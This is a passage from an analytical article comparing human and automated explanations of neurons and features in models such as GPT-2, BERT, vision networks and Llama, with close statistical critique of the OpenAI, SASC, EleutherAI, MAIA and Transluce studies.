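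However, much of the evidence suggests that scores are low because the neurons are hard to explain. The contractors' explanations fell 0.82 short of a perfect score and GPT-4's 0.85, so a writer as good as the contractors would remove less than 4 per cent of GPT-4's shortfall. Scores also changed with the neurons being explained, even when the explainer's skill did not. They were lower in later layers, fell sharply when the method was applied to larger models, and improved when the researchers trained models with a different activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output.

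The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers looked for directions instead of neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer and has an activation on each token, as a neuron does. The researchers started with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, and then adjusted the weights to bring the direction's activations closer to the simulator's predictions. They repeated these two steps until the direction fitted its explanation well. In layer 10, the directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons.

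The researchers chose the directions to score well, so 0.718 does not measure how well GPT-4 explains things in general. A direction that a sentence describes well may also play little part in the model's own computation. But the experiment shows that the same explainer and simulator can get high scores when the pattern is simple, so the explainer probably doesn't cause most of the shortfall on neurons.

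Readers raised the same point when the paper appeared. In the forum discussion *New OpenAI Paper*, one commenter predicted that a future model would explain all of its own neurons with scores above 0.5. Another doubted that any explainer could do this, because some neurons are polysemantic.

Both accounts are probably partly right: weak explanations account for the gap between GPT-4 and the contractors, and the nature of the neurons accounts for most of the gap between the contractors and a perfect score. But the contractors may not have been the best explainers available, and in Transluce's later comparison the automated method outperformed a human expert.

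OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 in the published data, or 0.6 per cent of the total. OpenAI described most of these well-explained neurons as "not very interesting". The slides' example of a successful explanation, "words and phrases related to performing actions correctly or properly", scored only 0.42.

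### A better prompt helped the weaker model

Lee and colleagues tested whether the original prompt had limited the quality of GPT-4's explanations. The best of their simpler prompts, Summary, contained the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. It used 959 tokens per neuron, compared with 2,338 for the original. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote explanations from the old and new prompts, and a third model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, served as the simulator.

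The first column of figures below is for random neurons, and the second is for neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data. The last column gives the blind judges' average ratings of explanations of neurons that had scored above 0.35.

| Explainer and prompt | Score, random neurons | Score, better-explained neurons | Human rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original | 0.096 | 0.242 | 3.49 |
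| GPT-3.5, Summary | 0.125 | 0.293 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4, original | 0.121 | 0.228 | 4.37 |
| GPT-4, Summary | 0.124 | 0.225 | 4.40 |

The new prompt clearly helped GPT-3.5, raising its average score on random neurons by 0.029. Changing the layout made almost the same difference as replacing GPT-4 with the contractors. For GPT-4, however, none of the differences between prompts was statistically significant overall, so there is little reason to think a clearer prompt would have let it catch up with the contractors.

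Layout could still matter a great deal for a single neuron, such as one in layer 5 that activates on the letters "amy". GPT-4 explained it as "words ending in 'amy'" when given the original prompt, and the judges rated that explanation 4.2. When brackets marked the active tokens instead, GPT-4 wrote "adjectives related to texture", perhaps because of words like "creamy", and the judges rated it 2.6. Such gains and losses seem to have cancelled out across many neurons.

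Judges rated GPT-4's explanations above 4 out of 5, which is surprisingly high given that explanations of such neurons had an average simulation score of about 0.23. The simulator may have been too weak to use the explanations, but the judges also had an easier task, since it is hard to tell from a neuron's activations that an explanation is too broad.

The table also gives reason to be cautious about using one model to score another. On the better-explained neurons, GPT-3.5 with the new prompt scored well above GPT-4, even though the judges rated GPT-4's explanations slightly higher. The two models explained different samples of neurons, which may fully account for this discrepancy. But the simulator was closely related to GPT-3.5 and may have handled GPT-3.5's wording more easily.

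### Errors in the highest-scoring explanations

Huang and colleagues tested 300 explanations chosen at random from those that scored at least 0.8, which ought to be the most trustworthy. For each one, they checked whether the neuron activated on 20 words or phrases that GPT-3.5 had chosen to fit the explanation. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and checked whether the explanation covered them.

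The explanations had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. This means that about a third of what they covered did not activate the neurons, and they missed half of what did. Their average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0 for explanations paired with random neurons.

One explanation was "days of the week". The neuron activated in a sentence about a music class on Wednesday, but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping. It also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, which mentions no day.

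The low recall partly results from strict scoring. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, whereas OpenAI claimed only that these explanations account for most of a neuron's strongest activations. The same rule makes the precision figure lenient, because even a faint activation counts as a success, so the precision of 0.64 is the more serious finding. It also fits the weakness that the researchers identified in OpenAI's scoring, which seldom detects overly broad explanations.

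Among these 300 explanations, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with OpenAI's score, so explanations that OpenAI scored at 0.95 were no more accurate on this test than those it scored at 0.8. OpenAI's score may still be useful, since all 300 explanations came from the narrow range at the top. Establishing whether explanations that score 0.8 are more accurate than those that score 0.2 would take a wider sample.

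Huang and colleagues also tested whether groups of neurons match an explanation better than single neurons. They trained a probe, a simple formula that combines several activations into one prediction, on neurons with similar explanations. The F1 score rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with 16. But a probe trained on 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so choosing neurons by their explanations added little. Even 0.69 may be a weak result, because a probe that always predicts a match would score 0.67 if half the test cases fit the explanation.

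Finally, Huang and colleagues tested whether the neurons have the effects that their explanations suggest. For example, a model given "The year after 2000 is" should continue with 2001. If a neuron carries the information about the year, then replacing its activation with its activation when the text says 2010 should change the answer to 2011. The researchers found no evidence of such effects in the neurons they tested. An explanation can therefore describe when a neuron activates without identifying anything the model uses it for. This would be true of a contractor's explanation as well as GPT-4's.

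### Volunteers and the Neuronpedia game

A commenter in *New OpenAI Paper* had suggested turning neuron explanation into a game like Foldit, in which volunteers work on the shapes of proteins. Neuronpedia, now a research tool, started as such a game in 2023. Players looked at the texts that activated a neuron, voted on existing explanations and wrote their own, which a language model scored. Scoring one explanation cost about 24 cents, so the founder, who paid for it himself, limited how many explanations a player could submit each day.

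Players on Neuronpedia could see their scores and try again, unlike someone who writes a single explanation and never learns the result. Many concluded that the scores were wrong. In the comments, one complained that "the correct answer got a very low ranking" and another about "GPT's incorrect answer, which scores more points". A third apologised for submitting so many answers to one neuron while trying different phrasings to beat GPT's explanation, which had the highest score despite missing an important feature.

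Players are not neutral judges of their own answers, and nobody knew the correct explanation of these neurons. A few comments are more persuasive because their writers had nothing to gain. One player who held the top score on a neuron said someone else's explanation was better. Another had first written a slightly better answer, but had to replace it with one the scorer would rank above GPT's.

Several complaints also match the fault that Huang and colleagues found. One player described the leading explanation of a neuron as "accurate by overgeneralizing" and thought a more specific one fitted the examples better. Another objected that "historical" was too broad for something that responded to Greek and Persian figures. A scorer that seldom penalises broad explanations gives players little credit for precision. The contractors faced the same problem, because OpenAI also scored their explanations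 by simulation. Where their explanations were more precise than GPT-4's, their average score of 0.18 may understate how much better those explanations were.

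## Researchers' labels for BERT and GPT-2 features

OpenAI's contractors narrowly outscored GPT-4 in 2023, but *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) reported the opposite result that year. Its automated method, SASC (Summarize and Score), scored higher on average than researchers' explanations of features of BERT, a language model from 2018. In 2024, EleutherAI found that language models and one of its own researchers explained features of GPT-2 about equally well. The BERT and GPT-2 comparisons are small, with human explanations of 31 features in one and 35 in the other, so a few unusual features or one person's habits could decide the outcome.

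### How SASC explains and scores a unit

SASC works on any unit that turns a text into a single number. It runs the three-word phrases from a body of text through the unit and finds the 50 that activate it most. It then prompts GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, with 30 of these, picked at random, to generate five possible explanations of what they have in common.

GPT-3 then tests each explanation by writing ten sentences that fit it and ten unrelated ones. The score is the difference in the unit's response to the two groups:

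score = (average response to related text − average response to unrelated text) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the unit's responses to the original body of text. Suppose σ is 2, and the unit averages 7 on the related sentences and 4 on the unrelated ones. The explanation then scores (7 − 4)/2, or 1.5σ. SASC keeps the explanation with the highest score.

SASC generates the related sentences from the explanation itself, so an overly broad explanation produces sentences that don't activate the unit, which lowers the score. Simulation rarely catches this error. But SASC's score hardly measures recall. If a unit responds to every day of the week, "Friday" would score about as well as "days of the week".

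Singh and colleagues first tried SASC on 54 artificial units with known answers. Each unit measured how close a text was in meaning to a keyphrase such as "sports" or "sarcasm". SASC recovered 88 per cent of the keyphrases, as judged by hand, and 75 per cent without the scoring step. It gave "defining or explaining something" for "definition", which counted as correct, but only "language" for "ungrammatical".

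In this default setting, the phrases for each unit came from a dataset on the unit's own topic, so the unit for "math" received phrases from texts about maths research. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that this inflated the result. When the phrases came from one of the other datasets, picked at random, SASC recovered 67 per cent. With heavy noise added to the units' responses, it recovered 68 per cent. SASC therefore often works, but nobody asked people to explain the artificial units, so we can't tell from these figures how it compares with a person.

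### SASC against hand-written labels

For the human comparison, Singh and colleagues used explanations from *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Yun and colleagues used a forerunner of SAEs to break BERT's activations down into 1,500 features, and labelled some of them by hand. The same feature can be active in any of BERT's 13 layers, numbered 0 to 12, and may respond to different things in different layers.

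SASC's explanations averaged 1.6σ, compared with 1.0σ for the hand-written ones. SASC scored higher in 19 of the 31 cases. The averages below come from the individual scores that Singh and colleagues published.

| Layers | Cases | Hand-written, average | SASC, average | SASC higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 and 4 | 9 | 2.9σ | 3.4σ | 5 |
| 6 and 8 | 4 | 0.6σ | 0.7σ | 2 |
| 10 | 18 | 0.2σ | 0.9σ | 12 |

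Both kinds of explanation did much worse in the later layers. In layer 10, text based on a hand-written label activated the feature hardly more than unrelated text did.

SASC's lead is less secure than the averages suggest. If the two sets of explanations were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 12 would occur more than a quarter of the time. The lead in average score depends on two features, on which SASC scored more than 10σ above the hand-written labels. Without those two, the hand-written labels average 1.1σ and SASC's explanations average 1.0σ.

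Yun and colleagues labelled one of the two features, in layer 10, "Consecutive of noun (Enumerating)", meaning a list of nouns. This label scored −0.83σ, while SASC's explanation, "different aspects of culture, such as art, music, literature, history, and technology", scored 9.83σ. SASC's explanation is itself a list of nouns, and GPT-3 may well have written more such lists when asked for similar text. If so, the high score is evidence that the hand-written label was right.

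Yun and colleagues wrote their labels for people to read, two years before this score existed. Many of the labels resemble dictionary entries, such as "left. Verb. leaving, exiting", and others name a grammatical pattern, such as "Attributive Clauses" or "Repetitive structure detector". Singh and colleagues prompt GPT-3 for phrases "similar to the concept of" the explanation. A model given "Repetitive structure detector" could reasonably write about detectors, but the feature responds to sentences that repeat themselves. That label scored −0.36σ, while SASC's "versions or translations" scored 0.98σ.

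Wording made a large difference even when two explanations had nearly the same meaning, and in two cases the dictionary style of the hand-written labels helped. For a feature that responds to the word "light", the hand-written label included a dictionary definition and scored 6.25σ, while SASC's one-word explanation, "light", scored 3.43σ. The hand-written label for "left" in layer 4 scored 4.44σ, while SASC's "leaving or being left" scored 0.90σ.

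SASC may also have gained an advantage by choosing the best of five candidate explanations with the same score used in the comparison. If the candidates are equally good and the unit's responses to individual sentences vary by 1σ, a score based on ten related and ten unrelated sentences has a standard error of √(1/10 + 1/10), or 0.45σ. The highest of five such scores is then about 0.5σ too high on average, which is close to SASC's lead of 0.6σ. Scoring the chosen explanation again on new sentences would remove this advantage. Singh and colleagues may have done so, since seven of SASC's 31 scores are negative, which would be surprising if each were the highest of five.

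Singh and colleagues concluded only that SASC's explanations "can be of similar quality" to human ones without the manual work. To test whether the explanations were useful, they also trained simple classifiers on BERT's features and checked by hand whether the explanations of the 25 most heavily weighted features were relevant to the task. They found that 96 per cent were relevant for sorting news by topic and 35 per cent for recognising emotions in tweets. This test depends less on how GPT-3 processes a label, but 31 hand-written labels are too few for it, because the classifiers could choose from 19,500 combinations of feature and layer.

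### One researcher and 35 features

EleutherAI designed its comparison in July 2024 with human performance in mind, so its human explanations were at least written for that comparison. Language models of several sizes explained 350 features from an SAE trained on GPT-2, and Gonçalo Paulo, one of the researchers, explained 35. Llama-3 70B, an open model from Meta, scored the explanations by detection and fuzzing.

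As a control, the scorer also received random explanations instead of the ones written for the features. This serves the same purpose as labelling every vision neuron "depictions".

Better models wrote better explanations, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did somewhat better than the open models. EleutherAI found the models' explanations similar to Paulo's. His error bars in EleutherAI's chart of the scores are wider than the models' because he explained a tenth as many features.

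Paulo and colleagues later repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 9B, a newer model from Google, with human explanations of 100 features. The table gives the median scores. Llama 70B produced the fuzzing and detection scores for all the explanations.

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random explanation | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
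| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The human explanations scored higher than those of the smaller Llama model and about the same as those of the larger one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations were not much better than Llama 70B's this time, perhaps because the researchers had developed their prompts on Llama.

Random explanations scored almost exactly at chance, so vague or plausible wording alone did not raise scores. The researchers also had a model explain features with no learned meaning, taken from an SAE with random weights. Those explanations scored 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. The human explanations and Llama 70B's both scored well above these baselines.

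In fuzzing and detection, Llama 70B scored both its own explanations and the human ones, and its own phrasing may have been easier for it to process. The embedding score comes from a separate, much smaller model, and the human explanations were slightly ahead on it. A bias towards Llama's own wording could explain this, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

The tests may also have been too easy to show whether the human explanations were any more specific. When EleutherAI replaced the random non-activating texts with texts that activate the ten most similar features, detection accuracy for the models' GPT-2 explanations fell from more than 80 per cent to about chance. Part of the fall is because similar features often activate on the same texts, but the explanations were evidently also not specific enough to distinguish those features. If Paulo's explanations were more specific,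 a test against random texts would hardly have shown it.

The texts an explainer reads can matter more than the choice of explainer. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that responds to "buffer" and related words. Given the most strongly activating texts, the model described the concept of a buffer, which scored 0.80 on fuzzing. Given texts from across the whole activation range, it also identified "buff" and "Buffy", and scored 0.95. For a feature about food, the most strongly activating texts gave the better explanation, which scored 0.89 compared with 0.57.

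### What a sample of 35 can establish

The spread of scores in the later comparison gives a rough idea of how much EleutherAI could learn from 35 features. The middle half of the human fuzzing scores ran from 0.66 to 0.85, a range of 0.19. In a normal distribution, the middle half is 1.35 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation is about 0.14. If scores for GPT-2 features vary as much, the standard errors of the averages are:

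- 35 features: 0.14/√35 = 0.024
- 350 features: 0.14/√350 = 0.0075

The standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(0.024² + 0.0075²), or 0.025. The 95 per cent margin of error is about twice that, or ±0.05. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 35 human explanations, so having the models explain more features would barely reduce it.

A sample of 35 is easily large enough to show that a person's explanations are better than random ones. In the later comparison that gap was 0.24 on fuzzing, about ten times the standard error. But the sample is too small to rank a person among the models. Llama 8B and Llama 70B differed by only 0.06 on fuzzing and 0.04 on detection. A researcher exactly as good as Llama 70B could by chance have scored halfway down to Llama 8B, or the same distance above Llama 70B. A study of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true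 difference of about 0.07. EleutherAI called the explanations similar, but it could not rule out a difference as large as the one between the two Llama models.

Comparing Paulo with a model on the same 35 features would reduce the margin of error, because some features are hard for everyone. If their scores had a correlation of 0.8, the margin would shrink from ±0.05 to about ±0.03.

The later comparison has 100 human explanations, while Paulo and colleagues tested the models on more than 500 features. With these sample sizes, the margin of error is about ±0.03 for a difference in averages and ±0.04 for a difference in medians. The human lead over Llama 8B was 0.05 on fuzzing, 0.04 on detection and 0.07 on embedding, so it is probably real. The differences from Llama 70B were 0.03 or less and could all be due to chance.

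These margins cover only the choice of features, not differences between people, which a study of one person cannot measure. Paulo was also an unusual subject because he ran EleutherAI's scoring experiments and knew the test better than almost anyone. Another researcher might have scored lower, or written explanations that people found more useful but that did worse on detection and fuzzing.

Suppose that researchers' long-run average scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. One person's average over 35 features then estimates the average for researchers in general with a standard error of √(0.05² + 0.14²/35), or 0.055. Having that person explain 350 features would reduce the standard error only to 0.051. Having five researchers explain seven features each would reduce it to √(0.05²/5 + 0.14²/35), or 0.033, with the same number of explanations as Paulo wrote.

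## Researchers with the same tools as the MAIA agent

In the comparisons so far, people mostly wrote explanations after looking at a fixed set of exemplars. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024), eight interpretability researchers could also experiment by making new images and seeing how strongly a neuron in a vision network activated on them. They had the same tools and instructions as MAIA, the automated agent they were compared with.

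The human experts did better than MAIA on two of the three networks in the main test, and on all three when crowd workers used the explanations to predict which photographs activate a neuron. These results favour the experts more than the paper suggests when it calls MAIA's explanations "comparable to those generated by expert human experimenters".

### Experimenting instead of reading exemplars

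MAIA combines GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, with a library of Python functions. GPT-4V writes a short program, receives the results, revises its hypothesis and writes another program until it is ready to give an explanation. The functions allow it to:

- retrieve the 15 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, that activate the neuron most, with the active regions highlighted
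- generate images from a text prompt, using a model called Stable Diffusion
- edit an image by following an instruction such as "replace the bowtie with a plain shirt"
- have a separate copy of GPT-4V, which knows nothing of the current hypothesis, describe images or summarise what they have in common
- keep a log of experiments for use in later steps.

Suppose all 15 exemplars show dogs wearing bow ties. Someone who only looks at the exemplars can't tell whether the neuron responds to dogs, to bow ties or only to the two together. A researcher with these tools can generate images of a child in a bow tie and a dog without one. If the neuron activates on the child but not on the dog, it responds to bow ties.

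This baseline measures how well people choose experiments and interpret the results, in addition to the pattern recognition that a baseline based on exemplars alone measures. Because the experts had the same tools as MAIA, it could not do better simply by having information they lacked.

MAIA explained 100 neurons in each of three networks: ResNet-152, an image classifier; DINO, which learned from images without labels; and CLIP, which learned to match images with text. The experts explained a quarter of these neurons from each layer, or about 25 per network. They all knew Python and wrote and ran their programs in a notebook. They used a median of seven interactions per neuron, but as many as 39 for some difficult neurons. This is far more effort than the half-minute per neuron that crowd workers spent on the descriptions used to train MILAN. Only one expert explained each neuron, so the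 results do not show how much experts differ.

### Scoring explanations with generated images

The main test measures how well an explanation predicts which new images will activate the neuron. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4 receives an explanation and writes seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images. For "intricate masks", the first group might include "A Venetian mask" and the second "A red bus".
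2. The researchers pool the prompts from MAIA, MILAN and the expert, which makes 42 prompts for a neuron.
3. For each explanation, another copy of GPT-4 picks the seven prompts from the pool that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.
4. DALL-E 3, an image generator, turns these prompts into images, and the researchers average the neuron's real activations on each group of seven.

A good explanation should produce a high average on the matching images and a low one on the others.

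Pooling the prompts helps expose incomplete explanations. Suppose a neuron responds to trains and dogs, but one explanation mentions only trains. If the pool includes prompts about dogs from another explanation, GPT-4 may pick these as poor matches for "trains". The neuron will activate on them, which lowers the score of "trains". If no explanation mentions dogs, the test is unlikely to reveal the omission.

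Pooling can also make a broad explanation look better than it is. Suppose a neuron outputs 8 on dogs and 1 on everything else. MAIA and the expert both write "dogs", while MILAN writes "animals", and two of the seven prompts that GPT-4 writes for "animals" are about dogs. On those seven prompts, "animals" would average (2 × 8 + 5 × 1)/7, or 3. But the pool contains 21 prompts about animals, 16 of them about dogs. A random seven of these would average 6.3, not far below the 8 for "dogs". The test understates the difference between the two explanations because most of the dog prompts in the pool were written for the more precise one.

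### Results by network and layer

The table shows the average activation on matching images minus the average on unrelated ones, calculated from the published figures. The overall rows weight each layer by its number of neurons. The neuron counts apply to MAIA and MILAN, and the experts explained about a quarter as many neurons.

| Network and layer | Neurons | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
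| ResNet-152, conv. 1 | 10 | 3.85 | 3.75 | 4.67 |
| ResNet-152, res. 1 | 15 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| ResNet-152, res. 2 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| ResNet-152, res. 3 | 25 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 2.01 |
| ResNet-152, res. 4 | 30 | 3.37 | 5.36 | 5.90 |
| ResNet-152, overall | 100 | 1.56 | 2.17 | 2.69 |
| DINO, MLP 1 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| DINO, MLP 3 | 5 | −0.33 | −0.06 | −0.34 |
| DINO, MLP 5 | 20 | −0.16 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
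| DINO, MLP 7 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 2.04 |
| DINO, MLP 9 | 25 | 4.65 | 7.12 | 9.70 |
| DINO, MLP 11 | 25 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 1.88 |
| DINO, overall | 100 | 1.35 | 2.15 | 3.30 |
| CLIP, res. 1 | 10 | −0.24 | 0.03 | −0.50 |
| CLIP, res. 2 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.39 | −0.59 |
| CLIP, res. 3 | 30 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| CLIP, res. 4 | 40 | 2.26 | 3.51 | 3.63 |
| CLIP, overall | 100 | 1.06 | 1.66 | 1.42 |

MAIA beat MILAN on all three networks. The experts beat MAIA on ResNet and, by a wider margin, on DINO, but MAIA did slightly better than the experts on CLIP.

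The experts led MAIA on DINO by more than the published averages show. For matching images, those averages are 1.93 for MAIA and 1.97 for the experts, but the experts' results for the individual layers average about 2.75, so 1.97 is probably a mistake.

In most of the early layers, none of the explanations predicted much. The experts' lead comes mainly from the later layers, where explanations worked better, but the samples there are small. The experts explained only about six of the 25 neurons in DINO's MLP 9, which accounts for almost three-quarters of their overall result on that network. Neurons in some layers also output much larger numbers than in others, so a few layers can dominate an average. Rott Shaham and colleagues say the overall pattern was the same when they adjusted for this using activation percentiles.

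They also tested MAIA with different tools, only on the neurons that the experts had explained. The table shows the same difference between matching and unrelated images as before.

| Explainer | ResNet-152 | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA, exemplars only | 1.99 | 1.85 | 0.44 |
| MAIA, images from Stable Diffusion | 2.23 | 2.21 | 1.87 |
| MAIA, images from DALL-E 3 | 3.11 | 2.15 | 2.44 |
| Experts | 2.69 | 3.30 | 1.42 |

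With Stable Diffusion, MAIA did about as well on the experts' neurons as it had on all 100, so an easier sample probably doesn't explain the experts' lead. Generating images helped MAIA a lot on CLIP but only a little on the other networks. The study has no corresponding result for experts who saw only exemplars, so we can't determine from it how much the tools helped people.

MAIA overtook the experts on ResNet when it used DALL-E 3. But DALL-E 3 also made the test images, so MAIA had experimented with the same kind of image it was later scored on, while the experts had used the standard tools.

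A practical test without experts gives more evidence that experiments are useful. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures in which each dog breed usually appeared against a particular background, then tested it with the backgrounds changed. Its accuracy was 73.1 per cent. A classifier using only the 22 neurons that MAIA judged to respond to a breed regardless of background reached 83.7 per cent. When the researchers chose neurons using GPT-4V's descriptions of exemplars, accuracy was only 69.0 per cent. The comparison is not quite equal, because the researchers asked MAIA specifically about backgrounds but, with GPT-4V, simply kept the neurons whose descriptions mentioned dogs.

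### Whether the test favours good image prompts

An explanation can do well in the main test only if GPT-4 can turn it into prompts and DALL-E 3 can draw them. MAIA tests its hypotheses by writing image prompts, so the explanations it settles on will often have already worked as prompts. The experts could test theirs the same way, but MILAN could not, which probably adds to MAIA's lead over MILAN. MAIA may also have an advantage over the experts because it runs on a model closely related to the one that writes and matches the prompts.

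Some accurate explanations are also hard to turn into images. For example, some neurons in vision networks respond to a wheel-and-spoke pattern found in both flower petals and bicycle tyres. An expert who described this pattern abstractly would get credit only if GPT-4 named suitable objects.

In an appendix, Rott Shaham and colleagues report a test without generated images. Crowd workers read an explanation, looked at four sets of four ImageNet photographs, and tried to pick the set that strongly activated the neuron. The other three sets were random, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. Ten people did each task, and the test covered 25 neurons per network. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

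| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0 | 78.5 | 85.5 |
| DINO | 48.0 | 67.4 | 81.2 |
| CLIP | 57.2 | 65.2 | 69.6 |

People made better predictions from the experts' explanations than from MAIA's on every network, including CLIP, where MAIA had been ahead in the main test. We would expect this reversal if generated images favoured MAIA, but the experts' lead on CLIP is small enough to be chance. Their lead of 14 percentage points on DINO is much less likely to be chance.

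The published margins of error are about 4 to 6 percentage points, which would be right only if all 250 answers for a network were independent. But ten people judged each explanation and would often have been right or wrong together, so the real margins are wider. Explanations also gained little from being specific, because the photographs were random, like the texts in earlier studies.

### Synthetic neurons with known answers

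Like OpenAI with its neuron puzzles, Rott Shaham and colleagues tested explainers on artificial neurons with known answers. They built 85 synthetic neurons, each a program that checks an image for a named concept and outputs a confidence score for its presence. Some respond to a single concept, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, or to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

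*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that an agent tested on reproducing earlier analyses can score well by recalling memorised answers, and that the reference explanations may be subjective or incomplete. Synthetic neurons largely avoid these problems.

The experts explained a quarter of the synthetic neurons, using the same tools as before. Crowd workers then saw the correct answer and two explanations, and chose the explanation that matched the answer better. They preferred MAIA's explanation to MILAN's in 73 per cent of comparisons, the experts' to MILAN's in 83 per cent, and MAIA's to the experts' in 53 per cent.

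That last result is effectively a tie. A quarter of the 85 neurons is about 21, and ten judges made each comparison, which gives roughly 210 judgements. Even if these were all independent, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. The published margin of error, 0.1 points, is far too small for a sample of this size.

The comparisons with MILAN suggest that the experts did better than MAIA. Judges preferred the experts' explanations to MILAN's by odds of 4.9 to 1, and MAIA's to MILAN's by 2.7 to 1. If preferences were consistent, the experts should beat MAIA by 4.9/2.7, or about 1.8 to 1, which is 64 per cent of the time. But they won 47 per cent of their direct comparisons with MAIA. The comparison between MAIA and MILAN probably covered all 85 neurons, so a difference in samples could explain part of the gap.

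These choices measure accuracy better for some pairs of explanations than for others. In one example the correct answer is "tail", and the explanations are "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". Only one mentions tails, so judges can choose by accuracy. If both had mentioned tails, judges would have had to choose by wording or level of detail. An even split could therefore mean that MAIA and the experts were both nearly always right, or that they were wrong equally often.

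The synthetic neurons are also easier to describe than many real ones. The concept detector can't recognise edges or abstract arrangements such as the wheel-and-spoke pattern, so the synthetic neurons only cover concepts with simple names. The experts and MAIA could tie on these neurons even if the experts are better at explaining real ones.

### Limits of the shared tools

Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA sometimes stopped experimenting too early. In one case it generated an underwater image that activated a neuron more than any exemplar did, then gave an overly specific explanation based on that single image. They conclude that MAIA still needs human supervision to catch confirmation bias and conclusions drawn from too few examples.

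The tools were unreliable for both MAIA and the experts. Stable Diffusion could fail to draw "a flagpole without a flag", and the editing model sometimes removed the wrong object. Giving MAIA and the experts the same tools is a fair way to compare how well they experiment, but it may underestimate what experts can do with tools they choose themselves. For example, an expert might edit a photograph by hand or search for a real one that distinguishes between two hypotheses.

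MAIA also edits only the image, so its experiments can show that a bow tie causes a neuron to activate, but not how that activation affects the rest of the network. Atkinson and Feucht therefore call for tests such as ablation scoring as well.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to MAIA that looks for the visual cues an image classifier relies on and then checks its conclusions. To do this, it generates images with and without the supposed cue and measures the classifier's response. If the responses to the two groups differ too little, it starts experimenting again. In one case it first concluded that a classifier recognised teddy bears by their educational setting, then found that the highest scores came from images of children interacting with the bears. On 130 classifiers with known,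 deliberately added dependencies, it did better than agents without this check.

This should reduce confirmation bias, but the check closely resembles the image-prompt test used to score MAIA. In a future comparison scored that way, experts would need the same chance to test and revise their explanations.

Other researchers have since involved people in studies of vision neurons, but without giving them an agent's tools. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers judge whether images contained the concept named in an explanation, and compared the workers' answers with the neuron's activations. A method that describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", produced the best explanations, outperforming recent methods based on language models, including MAIA.

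*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) asked people to write explanations, but only from exemplars. For each of two SAE features, the 21 initial participants looked at five images, wrote an explanation and then predicted activations on other images. This took them 25 minutes on average, so the researchers limited the study to two features.

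## Transluce's expert, who could see the scores

In October 2024, the research lab Transluce let a human expert see the simulation score and revise explanations to raise it. The expert's explanations of 100 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average score of 0.55, compared with 0.61 for an automated method. Choi and colleagues, who ran the comparison, say that their method's descriptions "out-perform human descriptions".

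This apparent reversal of OpenAI's 2023 result may partly reflect the setup. The automated method had 25 attempts at each neuron, while the expert had about three. The main simulator was also trained on explanations that a model wrote.

### How the automated method chooses an explanation

Neurons in this Llama model can have negative as well as positive activations, and Choi and colleagues explained the two separately. One neuron has its highest activations in texts about the eastern Sierra and the east coast, and its lowest in texts about Portland and Puget Sound.

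The exemplars came from a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text, which the researchers divided into training, validation and test texts. The method has three steps:

1. The explainer, a version of OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, sees 10 to 20 of the training texts that activate the neuron most, with brackets around the active tokens. It writes an explanation, then starts again with a different selection of texts, until there are 25.
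2. A simulator scores each explanation on 25 validation texts, of which 20 are top-activating and five are random.
3. The researchers keep the explanation with the highest score.

This is called best-of-k sampling, here with k = 25. It helps because the attempts vary so much. For one neuron in the last layer, five attempts scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86, so a single attempt would probably have missed the pattern. The worst two describe technical terms or official documentation, while the best lists word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB".

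Choi and colleagues also improved the explainer through distillation. They had GPT-4o-mini write 50 explanations for each of 2,000 neurons, then trained it further on the best ones. The original model would need about 150 attempts to match what the distilled model achieves with 50. They used the distilled model for the comparison with the expert and for a public database of explanations of every neuron. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,000 neurons from that database produced a cheaper explainer that scored slightly higher than the distilled GPT-4o-mini.

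The method seems to benefit more from variety than from careful thought. GPT-4o-mini's scores fell when the researchers asked it to reason step by step, which they attribute to less varied attempts. Its scores also fell when they showed it more worked examples. Lack of variety can't fully explain this second drop, since it happened even with a single attempt.

### The expert's six hours

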